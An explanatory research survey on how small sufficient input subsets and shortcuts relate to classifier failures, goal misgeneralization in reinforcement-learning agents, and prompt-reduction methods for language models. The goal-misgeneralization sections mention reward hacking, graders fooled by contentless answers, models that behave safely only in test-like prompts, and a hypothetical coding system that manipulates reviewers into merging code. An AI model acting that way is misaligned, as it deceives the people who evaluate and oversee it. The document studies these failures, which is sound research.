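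The definition of sufficiency may also affect whether small or large subsets predict failure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that the size of robustly sufficient subsets helps to detect wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs. A doubtful decision would probably need more fixed pixels for a robust guarantee, so a large subset would be the warning sign.

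### Corrupted photographs

Carter and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with added corruptions. The networks performed almost equally well on small subsets of each image's pixels and on the full corrupted images. If decisions based on few pixels were fragile, the networks should have done much worse on the subsets.

| Network | Average subset, clean images | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Accuracy, selected 5% of corrupted images |
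|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.36% | 92.52% | 69.44% | 70.65% |
| ResNet18 | 2.53% | 95.17% | 75.08% | 75.15% |
| VGG16 | 2.18% | 93.69% | 74.14% | 73.95% |

ResNet20 scored slightly higher on the fragments (70.65%) than on the full images (69.44%), but the difference means little because the first figure comes from one network and the second is the average of five. More importantly, the last two columns should be nearly equal however fragile the network is, because the search preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. The result shows that a fragment needn't do worse than the full image on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show that the cues survive corruption. Testing that would require finding a subset on the clean photograph, corrupting the photograph, and checking whether the same pixels still produce the same answer.

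The table doesn't support ranking networks by subset size either. VGG16 had the smallest subsets and lost the least accuracy to corruption, 19.6 points, compared with 20.1 for ResNet18 and 23.1 for ResNet20. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, and Carter and colleagues avoid comparing subset sizes between networks because the networks' confidence scores aren't on a common scale. The networks they trained with randomly dropped pixels had larger subsets and higher accuracy on corrupted images, but dropping pixels might cause each effect independently.

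View counts look better on this kind of shift. Kawano and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of distortion at five levels, and measured the average view count and accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each of the 75 resulting sets. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.92. Severity probably explains much of this, since heavy blur both destroys views and causes errors. A user can therefore use the count to detect that images have become too poor for the network, but only by measuring it on the damaged images, not on clean ones beforehand.

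Having many views does not protect a classifier from failing on new data if they all show the same shortcut. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, give the familiar example of a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. A photo of a cow in a pasture could contain half a dozen patches of grass, each a separate view sufficient for the network to predict "cow". Despite the high number of views, the network would still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

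### Many small subsets or fewer large ones

Two networks with similar accuracy can respond very differently when parts of an image are removed. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and replaced removed patches with the matching parts of a blurred copy. They searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the subsets that still kept half the confidence.

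| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Partial sets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T, modernised convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
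| DeiT-S taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Newer convolutional networks have many small sufficient sets, and ordinary transformers have fewer and larger ones. Older convolutional networks are an exception, with sets about as large as DeiT-S's but fewer of them. The designs differ more clearly in the last column, where Swin-T and DeiT-S lose confidence gradually as patches are removed and the ResNets lose it abruptly. For the ResNets, though, another combination of patches can often suffice instead.

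ConvNeXt-T has many small sets and also loses confidence gradually, so a model can have both properties. Part of the cause is how the network rescales its internal signals. Convolutional networks usually rescale each signal channel separately (batch normalisation), whereas transformers usually rescale across channels (layer normalisation). When Jiang and colleagues changed variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T from layer to batch normalisation, the number of partial sets fell by nearly 80%, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the decision.

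It is unclear which behaviour is safer. Jiang and colleagues suspect that relying on a few local features makes a network easier to fool, but they say they lack the evidence to settle this. They cite an earlier experiment in which half of each image's regions were removed at random. DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. The number and size of the two networks' sufficient sets would hardly have predicted such a gap. The count of partial sets fits it better, though ResNet50's accuracy probably also fell because it handles unfamiliar filler poorly, as Jain and colleagues documented. For the same reason, any comparison of subset sizes between architectures partly measures how each one reacts to the filler.

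Networks also differ in where the evidence lies. For *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) searched for compact regions that preserve a network's output when a blurred and distorted version of the same photograph fills the rest. They measured overlap between two regions as their shared area divided by their combined area. When the search preserved the class probability, the regions for a small vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny overlapped by only 0.13 on average. Regions from repeated searches on the same network overlapped by about 0.6, so randomness in the search explains only part of the difference. But the study used one trained network of each kind, and Carter and colleagues had found that even two networks of the same design respond very differently to each other's fragments. The difference may therefore come from the individual networks as much as from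 their architectures.

If two networks rely on different evidence for the same correct answer, a change in the data could cause only one of them to fail, even when their test scores and subset sizes were identical before the change.

### New datasets that contain the old shortcut

Researchers usually look for such failures by testing a model on a dataset from another source, but this exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined whether such tests reveal reliance on shortcuts in models trained on SQuAD to mark the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other question-answering datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question.

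To measure reliance, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and calculated how much accuracy dropped on the second group. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. They also trained a model on each dataset and measured its reliance the same way. Where the paper gives two values of τ, the table shows both.

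| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Drop without the shortcut, for a model trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81–0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76–0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD, the models' own source | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions was almost unrelated to shortcut reliance, and the ordinary SQuAD score predicted it better than accuracy on either NaturalQuestions or SearchQA. Choosing the best model by its accuracy on some of these outside datasets could lead to one with 23% more average dependence on shortcuts. The top model on NewsQA was not the least reliant on shortcuts, even though the overall ranking of models on NewsQA closely matched their ranking by shortcut reliance.

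The last column helps to explain this. Models trained on the other datasets relied on the same kinds of shortcut, in two cases about five times as much as the SQuAD model. A shortcut that works in both datasets can even raise a model's score on the new one, as in the row of Li's example where the shortcut's correlation is 0.70. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on TriviaQA depend heavily on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA is the best dataset for exposing them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also distort the rankings.

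Questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for other reasons, so the study's measure of reliance may include a drop in performance that has nothing to do with shortcuts. The study also covers only shortcuts that other researchers had already identified.

### Predicting failure from a network's internal geometry

Another approach examines how a network represents its training classes, rather than individual cues. Just before its final layer, an image classifier represents each image as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The images of a class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measure the cloud's effective dimension and its utility. Effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud spreads. Utility is low when the network has compressed the cloud more than separating the classes requires. They interpret low values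 as a sign that the network uses a small set of features.

Networks of several designs, trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, all reached test accuracy between 88% and 95%. To test them on new classes, each network was frozen and only a new final layer was trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor of accuracy on the new classes. Networks with low effective dimension and utility consistently did worse.

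Chou and colleagues then applied these measures to published ImageNet networks. For each of 20 designs, the software library PyTorch offers an older version and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. Where both measures favoured the same version, the researchers predicted that it would do better on nine other image collections. Their predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73.0%. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37.2% of the time.

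The two percentages don't seem to cover the same comparisons, since 37.2% is 67 out of 180, the number of comparisons all 20 designs would give. But in the published results for the 126 comparisons, the version with higher ImageNet accuracy won only about a third of the time, so the advantage is real. It is less general than it looks, because eight of the 14 designs in those comparisons belong to one family, RegNet. The predictions were right 81% of the time for RegNet, but no better than guessing for the three vision transformers (12 of 27).

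On corrupted versions of the original images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, and the link with compression disappeared. A network that uses few features may adapt badly to new classes without being especially sensitive to noise or blur. These results fit the idea that narrow reliance predicts failure, and fit it better than the pixel-subset results do, but only for the shift to new classes. Chou and colleagues didn't check whether the compressed networks used shortcuts, so that part of their explanation is an interpretation.

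### Typos, padding and paraphrases in language models

Language models can fail after changes much smaller than a switch to a new dataset. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. The changes were typos and spacing errors, extra characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, irrelevant text such as a persona, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. An LLM and human experts found that 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the information needed to answer.

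The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost to the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
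| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Actual rewording did little harm to any model except GPT-5, perhaps because an LLM wrote the paraphrases in a style that other LLMs handle well. Typos affected every model. The figures somewhat overstate the harm, because the worst of several alterations will usually score below the original by chance alone. Even so, a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so small differences on a leaderboard can depend on formatting.

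Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's right and wrong answers between differences in difficulty across questions and changes in the form of the same question. Changes in form accounted for about half the variation in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once and some answers might have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

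The commercial models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may be more robust. Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4 on three of the most harmful word-level changes.

The Brittlebench results suggest that characters with no bearing on the correct answer can still change a model's answer. This brittleness is not direct evidence of reliance on few cues, because a model that used only two words of a question would be unaffected by typos in the others. The same model can still be brittle and rely on few cues, because a fragment that is enough on its own may not be enough beside garbled text.

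No published study seems to have tested whether subset size predicts a large language model's errors. In 2024, Kawano and colleagues proposed extending their view counts to language models as a next step. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) has the closest measurement. It defines a passage's minimal context length as the length of the shortest stretch of text at the end of the passage from which a model predicts the next word or word piece correctly and confidently. Because this definition requires a correct prediction, it can't be used to compare the context lengths of correct and incorrect predictions.

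The experiment would be fairly simple. One could remove sentences from long prompts until the model's answer changed, record how many were left, and check whether that number distinguished right answers from wrong ones of equal confidence. Repeating the test on questions from another source would show whether a small number of remaining sentences also predicts which answers fail there.

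## Whether reliance on few cues predicts the wrong learned goal

A classifier that relies on the wrong cue gives wrong labels once the data change. A system that takes many actions in a row can also fail through goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. If reliance on few cues made this more likely, a small sufficient subset would be a reason to worry about a model's goals as well as its labels.

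*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system. They define a model as having a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing a particular task well. The model needn't represent the goal internally or want anything. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model also has the skills to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra tuning.

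One of their agents shows the difference between losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal. It had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it could often follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a loss of skill. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly around the obstacles and received repeated penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included its past rewards.

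### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places in the test levels, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starts did the same.

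An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. With so many levels, the 3.63-point gap isn't chance, but the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, which would take it past more coins. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. An agent that the team trained to seek the coin, using their company's proprietary method, got it in 71.70% of levels.

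When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it must have hit most of its coins by accident. The coin may have slightly influenced the agents in the original study, because those agents missed it a little less often than a policy blind to the coin would have.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and a larger share helped further. Shah's group found that varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

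The share of training examples in which the misleading cue must fail varies by task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. Under ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

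They also prove that a small share can fail. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a share α of training levels separates the two goals, and that training stops once the average reward is within *t* of the best possible. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each separating level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If

α ≤ *t*

then training can end with this agent. With 2% separating levels and a tolerance of 3%, for example, nothing in the average reward rules out the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible, and says nothing about how likely it is.

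Abdel Sadek's group had more success when a second program picked the training levels in which the agent's reward fell furthest short of the best possible. The mouse then learned to seek the cheese even when only 1% of the available levels had the cheese outside the corner. The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward, and in a third game a poor estimate made one version of the method do worse than ordinary training.

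### From an easy cue to a wrong goal

The argument that leads from cues to goals has four premises:

1. Training rewards several cues equally, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level.
2. The agent settles on a cue that is easy to learn.
3. Its skills carry over to new situations.
4. In those situations, the cue parts from the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization requires robust skills and a cue that later stops matching the goal. They call these conditions "by no means sufficient", because the agent might still learn the intended goal. Predicting that an agent will learn the wrong goal therefore depends mostly on the claim that agents settle on easy cues.

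Research on classifiers provides good evidence that training rewards several cues equally. In the toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, either position or shape was enough to distinguish stars from moons perfectly. Carter's image networks reached similar accuracy while responding to different pixels.

The evidence that learners settle on the easiest cue is weaker. Geirhos's network learned position rather than shape, but researchers often discover which cue was easy only by seeing which one the network learned. Langosco's group trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in mazes with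 crosses, diamonds, plusses and rings of several colours. Which cue is easiest to learn seems to depend on the particular objects and network, so researchers can't predict which cue an agent will follow from the task alone.

We can learn little from classifiers about whether skills carry over, because a classifier does only one thing. Shah and colleagues describe image shortcuts as wrong goals. On their reading, a skin-cancer classifier that responds to rulers has the goal of detecting rulers and retains the skill of detecting image features. This is consistent with their definition, but it lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict by calling the behavior a shortcut. With an agent, we can observe skills and goals separately, as when it avoids a monster and then runs past the coin.

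Whether a cue parts from the goal depends on the new situation, just as it does for classifiers under distribution shift.

The four premises require that the agent follow a wrong cue, but not that it use few cues. Relying on few cues would matter if agents that settle on a single cue tended to settle on a bad one, but there are clear cases of one without the other.

### Right goals from one cue, wrong goals from many

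A CoinRun agent trained with coins in varied places can learn to seek them, as its designers intended. When a coin is to its left, the pixels showing the coin and the agent's character might be enough to make it turn around. This sufficient subset is tiny, but the agent still has the intended goal. An agent that needed half the screen to choose the same move would be no better aligned with that goal.

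An agent can also rely on many cues and still learn the wrong goal. In a game called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. Collecting keys is the wrong goal, but doing it efficiently requires an agent to take account of walls, routes and the positions of many objects, so its sufficient subsets could easily be larger than those of an agent that seeks coins.

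Shah's group describe a more worrying hypothetical in which a company trains a coding system on human judgements of its work, and the system learns to get people to click "merge" rather than to write useful code. Such a system would have more ways to get that click if it understood its reviewers better, so making it use more of its input might increase the damage.

A sufficient subset also explains only one output, while a goal shows only over many decisions. Another of Shah's games has apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields that protect against them. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, and another on games of 200. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so both agents had reason to fetch shields. Later in the game, when most monsters were gone, the agent trained on short games kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An early decision to fetch a shield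 could have the same sufficient subset in both agents, perhaps a nearby shield and a monster, and that subset wouldn't show how the agents would differ later.

For this reason Langosco's formal definition deals with whole paths. It compares how probable a path would be for an agent heading for some goal with how probable it would be for a "device", a fixed set of responses with no goal behind them. A system that earns little reward has misgeneralized its goal if, on average over its paths,

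*p*<sub>agent</sub>(path) > *p*<sub>device</sub>(path)

The researchers tried this on artificial paths through a grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a path that mostly wandered at random got 0.07. Paths to the correct location also got 0.9999, so a high probability indicates only that the behaviour has a goal, and low reward is also needed to show that the goal is the wrong one. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments.

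*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) takes a similarly broad view of language models. It gives a language model many series of responses from successive stages of another model's training and prompts it to identify objectives that would explain the trends.

### Masking the coin and the end wall

The invisible-coin experiment was already a masking test, with the coin as the masked feature. It showed that the agent hardly needed the coin, but not what the agent was heading for instead. The table gives the expected behaviour of three possible agents.

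| Change to the level | Agent that seeks coins | Agent that seeks the end wall | Agent that moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin masked | probably explores to the right, where coins usually were | goes to the wall | goes right |
| Coin moved to the middle | gets the coin | goes to the wall | goes right |
| Coin moved, end wall made permeable | gets the coin | stays at the wall | passes through the wall |

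On a single level, masking the coin might not distinguish between agents that seek the coin, move right, or go to the wall. Moving the coin identifies the agent that seeks it, but only a permeable wall separates the other two. Langosco and colleagues also ran the permeable-wall test. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, so "move right" describes its goal better than "go to the wall".

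Their training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the game with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell once it had passed through. Masking the wall would therefore probably change the critic's output but leave the agent's moves mostly unchanged, so someone who tested only the critic would name the wrong goal.

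The SIS procedure, applied to the agent's score for the action "right", would return no pixels if the agent moved right by default even on a fully masked screen. In a post about their experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues make the related point that "move right" is a simple pattern of actions, which nobody could have identified as a simple feature of the input. If the procedure does return some pixels, they may well belong to a monster that the agent is about to jump over, in which case they would explain a skill but not the agent's goal.

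Masking can also leave an agent unable to act competently, which hides its goal. Langosco and colleagues cite changed contrast as something that can make an agent fail outright, much as the upside-down view did for Shah's agent. If an agent stopped moving once the end wall turned grey, it might have been heading for the wall, or the unfamiliar image might have disrupted its play. Moving the coin is a cleaner test because every object still looks as it did in training.

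No published study seems to link the size of sufficient subsets to the goals that agents learn. A first test could train CoinRun agents with the coin moved in different shares of levels, find sufficient subsets for their actions, and check whether subset size predicts how often they go for the coin. The result might well support a link, since an agent that always moves right needs very little evidence. Keys and Chests would be a harder test, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal there still needs plenty of evidence.

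### Wrong goals in language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization. Much of the evidence from language models comes from set-ups that researchers designed to produce the effect.

Shah's group gave an early example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The sample dialogues were all consistent with a goal of always asking at least one question, although the prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables.

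*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) comes closest to CoinRun. The correct option in its training questions was always A, just as the coin was always on the right, and the models learned to choose answers by position. The change also appeared on kinds of data outside this training, and further training without the bias reversed it unevenly. One simple cue clearly replaced the intended task, but each question called for only one choice, so "shortcut" describes the result about as well as "goal".

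A cue can also determine when a model behaves safely. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which harmful and harmless prompts had different writing styles. The models learned to rely on the style, so they behaved safely in tests but not in realistic situations. An auditor who writes formally could miss how a model behaves when an ordinary user makes typos.

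*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. If training is ambiguous between two goals, an agent may learn either. A model rewarded for answers that an evaluator approves may learn to predict the evaluator instead of reporting what it knows. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, because honesty and predicting the evaluator then earn the same reward. Real evaluators make mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that automated graders can reward answers with no content, such as the words "Thought process:". A model trained with such a grader can therefore learn to aim for the cue that the grader rewards.

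The evidence is thinner for agents that work through long tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studied which training environments help language-model agents in unfamiliar domains. Agents trained in environments that gave them more information to process did better in other domains, and the paper proposes adding small amounts of irrelevant detail during training. However, the study measured how well agents performed, not which goals they pursued, and an agent may not rely on all the information it is given. The results therefore don't show that relying on few cues leads agents to learn the wrong goal.

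Grading each step of an agent's work may not expose a wrong goal either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for models that grade individual steps comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence doesn't show that these models would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task, in which every step might look reasonable.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

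Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralization isn't enough to predict which goal a system will learn. Their examples also don't show how often systems learn the wrong goal, since they designed many of the examples to display the effect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that prediction is hard because training selects for behaviour, and very different motivations can produce the same well-rewarded behaviour.

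Brown and Young tried to predict agents' goals from their training. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a small maze, and trained many of them further on another object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to seek, and ran 100 games per pair.

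They first asked whether the agents had consistent preferences at all. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of 0 gives 50% and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences between objects, although nothing in their training required this.

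The agents' preferences reflected the whole history of training, and they continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the other feature of the second goal much less than it otherwise would. For example, an agent that has learned to seek red diamonds can find red crosses by their colour, so it has less need to learn to value the cross shape. This is the best evidence that reliance on one cue can keep an agent from learning another, but it applies equally whether or not the established cue is the intended one.

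Brown and Young then built a model with 57 parameters, shared across 298 agents, that predicts preferences from the list of training goals alone. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture how early goals shape later ones. The experiments also used a single network design, one random start per agent and at most two stages of training, whereas developers of large language models train them in several stages with quite different objectives.

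## How to detect such reliance in a large language model

Outsiders rarely know what data an LLM's developers used, so they can't predict its behavior from its training history and have to test the finished model. They can still use subset search, in which they remove parts of a prompt, keep each removal that leaves the answer unchanged, and examine what remains. They have to choose what to remove, what to put in its place, which answers count as the same, and how to judge whether the remaining text means anything.

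### What to remove and what to put in its place

LLMs read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Removing single tokens can find the smallest fragments, but removing larger units leaves text closer to what a model normally reads.

| Unit removed | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Finds the smallest fragments | Leaves garbled text and needs the most model calls |
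| Sentence | Leaves readable text | Keeps a whole sentence even if one word was enough |
| Solved example in the prompt | Shows which demonstrations matter | Also changes the number and order of the examples |
| Step of the model's written reasoning | Shows which steps the answer needs | Doesn't show which part of the prompt led to the step |

Deleting part of a prompt is simple, but it can add false evidence instead of just removing evidence. For example, deleting "not" from "The patient did not improve" reverses the meaning. Using a placeholder such as "[UNKNOWN]" avoids this, but it shows the model that information is missing, which may affect the answer. A tester can instead substitute another valid value, such as a different age or income. This keeps the prompt natural, but the result depends on which value the tester picks.

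*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) compared several replacements on two tasks. In one, an LLM read a client profile with 18 features and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5, where each prompt contained three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice. The models also named the three factors that had influenced them most.

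In the advisor task, the researchers replaced the factor that a model had named first with either a very different value or a blank. The recommendation changed in 61.5% of runs with the different value and in 53.1% with the blank. For the factor named third, the figures were 32.2% and 25.4%. The type of replacement therefore affected how often the recommendation changed, but the factor named first had the larger effect in both cases.

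In the risk task, swapping a risky passage for another of the same kind changed the score by at least one point in about 31% of runs, whether the model had named that factor first, second or third. If removing a passage changes such a score 30% of the time, that is weak evidence that its content mattered, because swapping in a similar passage changes the score about as often.

### When two answers count as the same

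The tester can compare answer letters for a multiple-choice question, but free text is harder to compare because an LLM may word the same answer differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs, and that removing a comma can unexpectedly change the answer. The tester therefore needs to run the full prompt several times first, to learn how much the answer varies when the prompt stays the same.

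Requiring answers to match word for word is too strict for most free text. A similarity score is more lenient, but it may barely distinguish "the payment is safe" from "the payment is not safe". Another LLM can judge whether the answers match, but LLM judges sometimes accept answers with no content. It is usually most reliable to extract the few facts that matter, such as a name, a number or a decision, and compare only those.

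A fragment can also pass by chance because the model's output varies between runs. A fragment that produces the original answer only half the time has a 25% chance of passing a check of two runs, and a search that tries hundreds of fragments will accept some like it. The final fragment should therefore be tested again on runs that were not used to select it.

### How to judge that the remainder is meaningless

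The most direct method is to show the fragment to people who know the subject and have them predict the answer. They should also see random fragments of the same length, because some answers are easy to guess from almost any fragment.

A second LLM can do the same job more cheaply, but its results are harder to interpret. If it can't predict the answer from a fragment, the fragment may work only because of a quirk of the first model. If it can, the fragment may be meaningful, or both models may have learned the same shortcut. The text fragments that Longpre and colleagues found often worked across models even though people could make little sense of them. A second model is useful for screening many fragments, but people should judge the important ones. The second model should not be trained on the fragments, because it could learn the answers from mask leakage.

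### What a search costs

A full backward sweep over a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 + 999 + … + 1 = 500,500 model calls. Searching first by sentence and then by token takes far fewer. If the prompt has 50 sentences of 20 tokens each and three sentences turn out to be enough, the second sweep covers only their 60 tokens.

| Search | Model calls | Tokens the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| One sweep over all tokens | 500,500 | 333 million |
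| Sweep over 50 sentences | 1,275 | 833,000 |
| Sweep over the 60 remaining tokens | 1,830 | 72,000 |
| Both stages together | 3,105 | 905,000 |

If the tester runs every candidate five times to deal with random variation, the two-stage search takes about 15,500 calls and the full sweep takes 2.5 million.

Grouping saves less when the evidence is spread out. If the model needs one word from each of ten sentences, all ten remain after the first stage, and the second sweep takes 20,100 calls. Grouping can also miss a fragment, because a sentence may contain both a cue for the answer and a word that counts against it, and the search may discard both together.

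A backward sweep also needs a score, but many online services return only an answer. In that case, the tester can repeat each run and use the share of runs that give the original answer as the score. Delta debugging does not need a score.

### Tools that shorten prompts

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied delta debugging to few-shot examples, the solved examples in a prompt that demonstrate a task. Their 1,749-character demonstration showed how to break a programming request into numbered constraints and join them in a logical expression. Their tool, DD-FSM, tested each shortened version by running the model on two new inputs. It accepted the version only if the logical expressions matched those from the full demonstration, and matched again on a second run.

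The tool removed an average of 65.3% of the characters across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each run at two levels of randomness. The share ranged from 38.4% for Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, which needed about 29 tokens.

| Part of the demonstration | Average share removed |
|---|---|
| Notes on how a request relates to the previous one | 72.6% |
| Constraint numbers, such as C1 | 53.6% |
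| Logical expressions | 50.6% |
| Text of the constraints | 45.5% |
| Request labels, such as P1 | 42.6% |

Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that the models need the "logical skeleton" of a demonstration but not its prose or the notes on relations. The difference is modest, since about half of the skeleton disappeared too, and the shares varied widely between runs. The surviving text still has meaning, because a person who saw some labels, constraints and an expression could probably work out the format. The experiment therefore shows that the demonstration was redundant, but it doesn't show that the models overinterpreted it.

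The shortened demonstrations were also less dependable than the tool's own checks suggest. In ten fresh runs at the lowest randomness setting, four of the six models reproduced the original results exactly. At the higher setting, three did. Giving each model's shortened demonstration to the other five models produced usable output in 22 of the 30 combinations, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. The version that worked for Qwen 2.5 32B worked for none of the others, so a fragment can depend heavily on the model used to find it.

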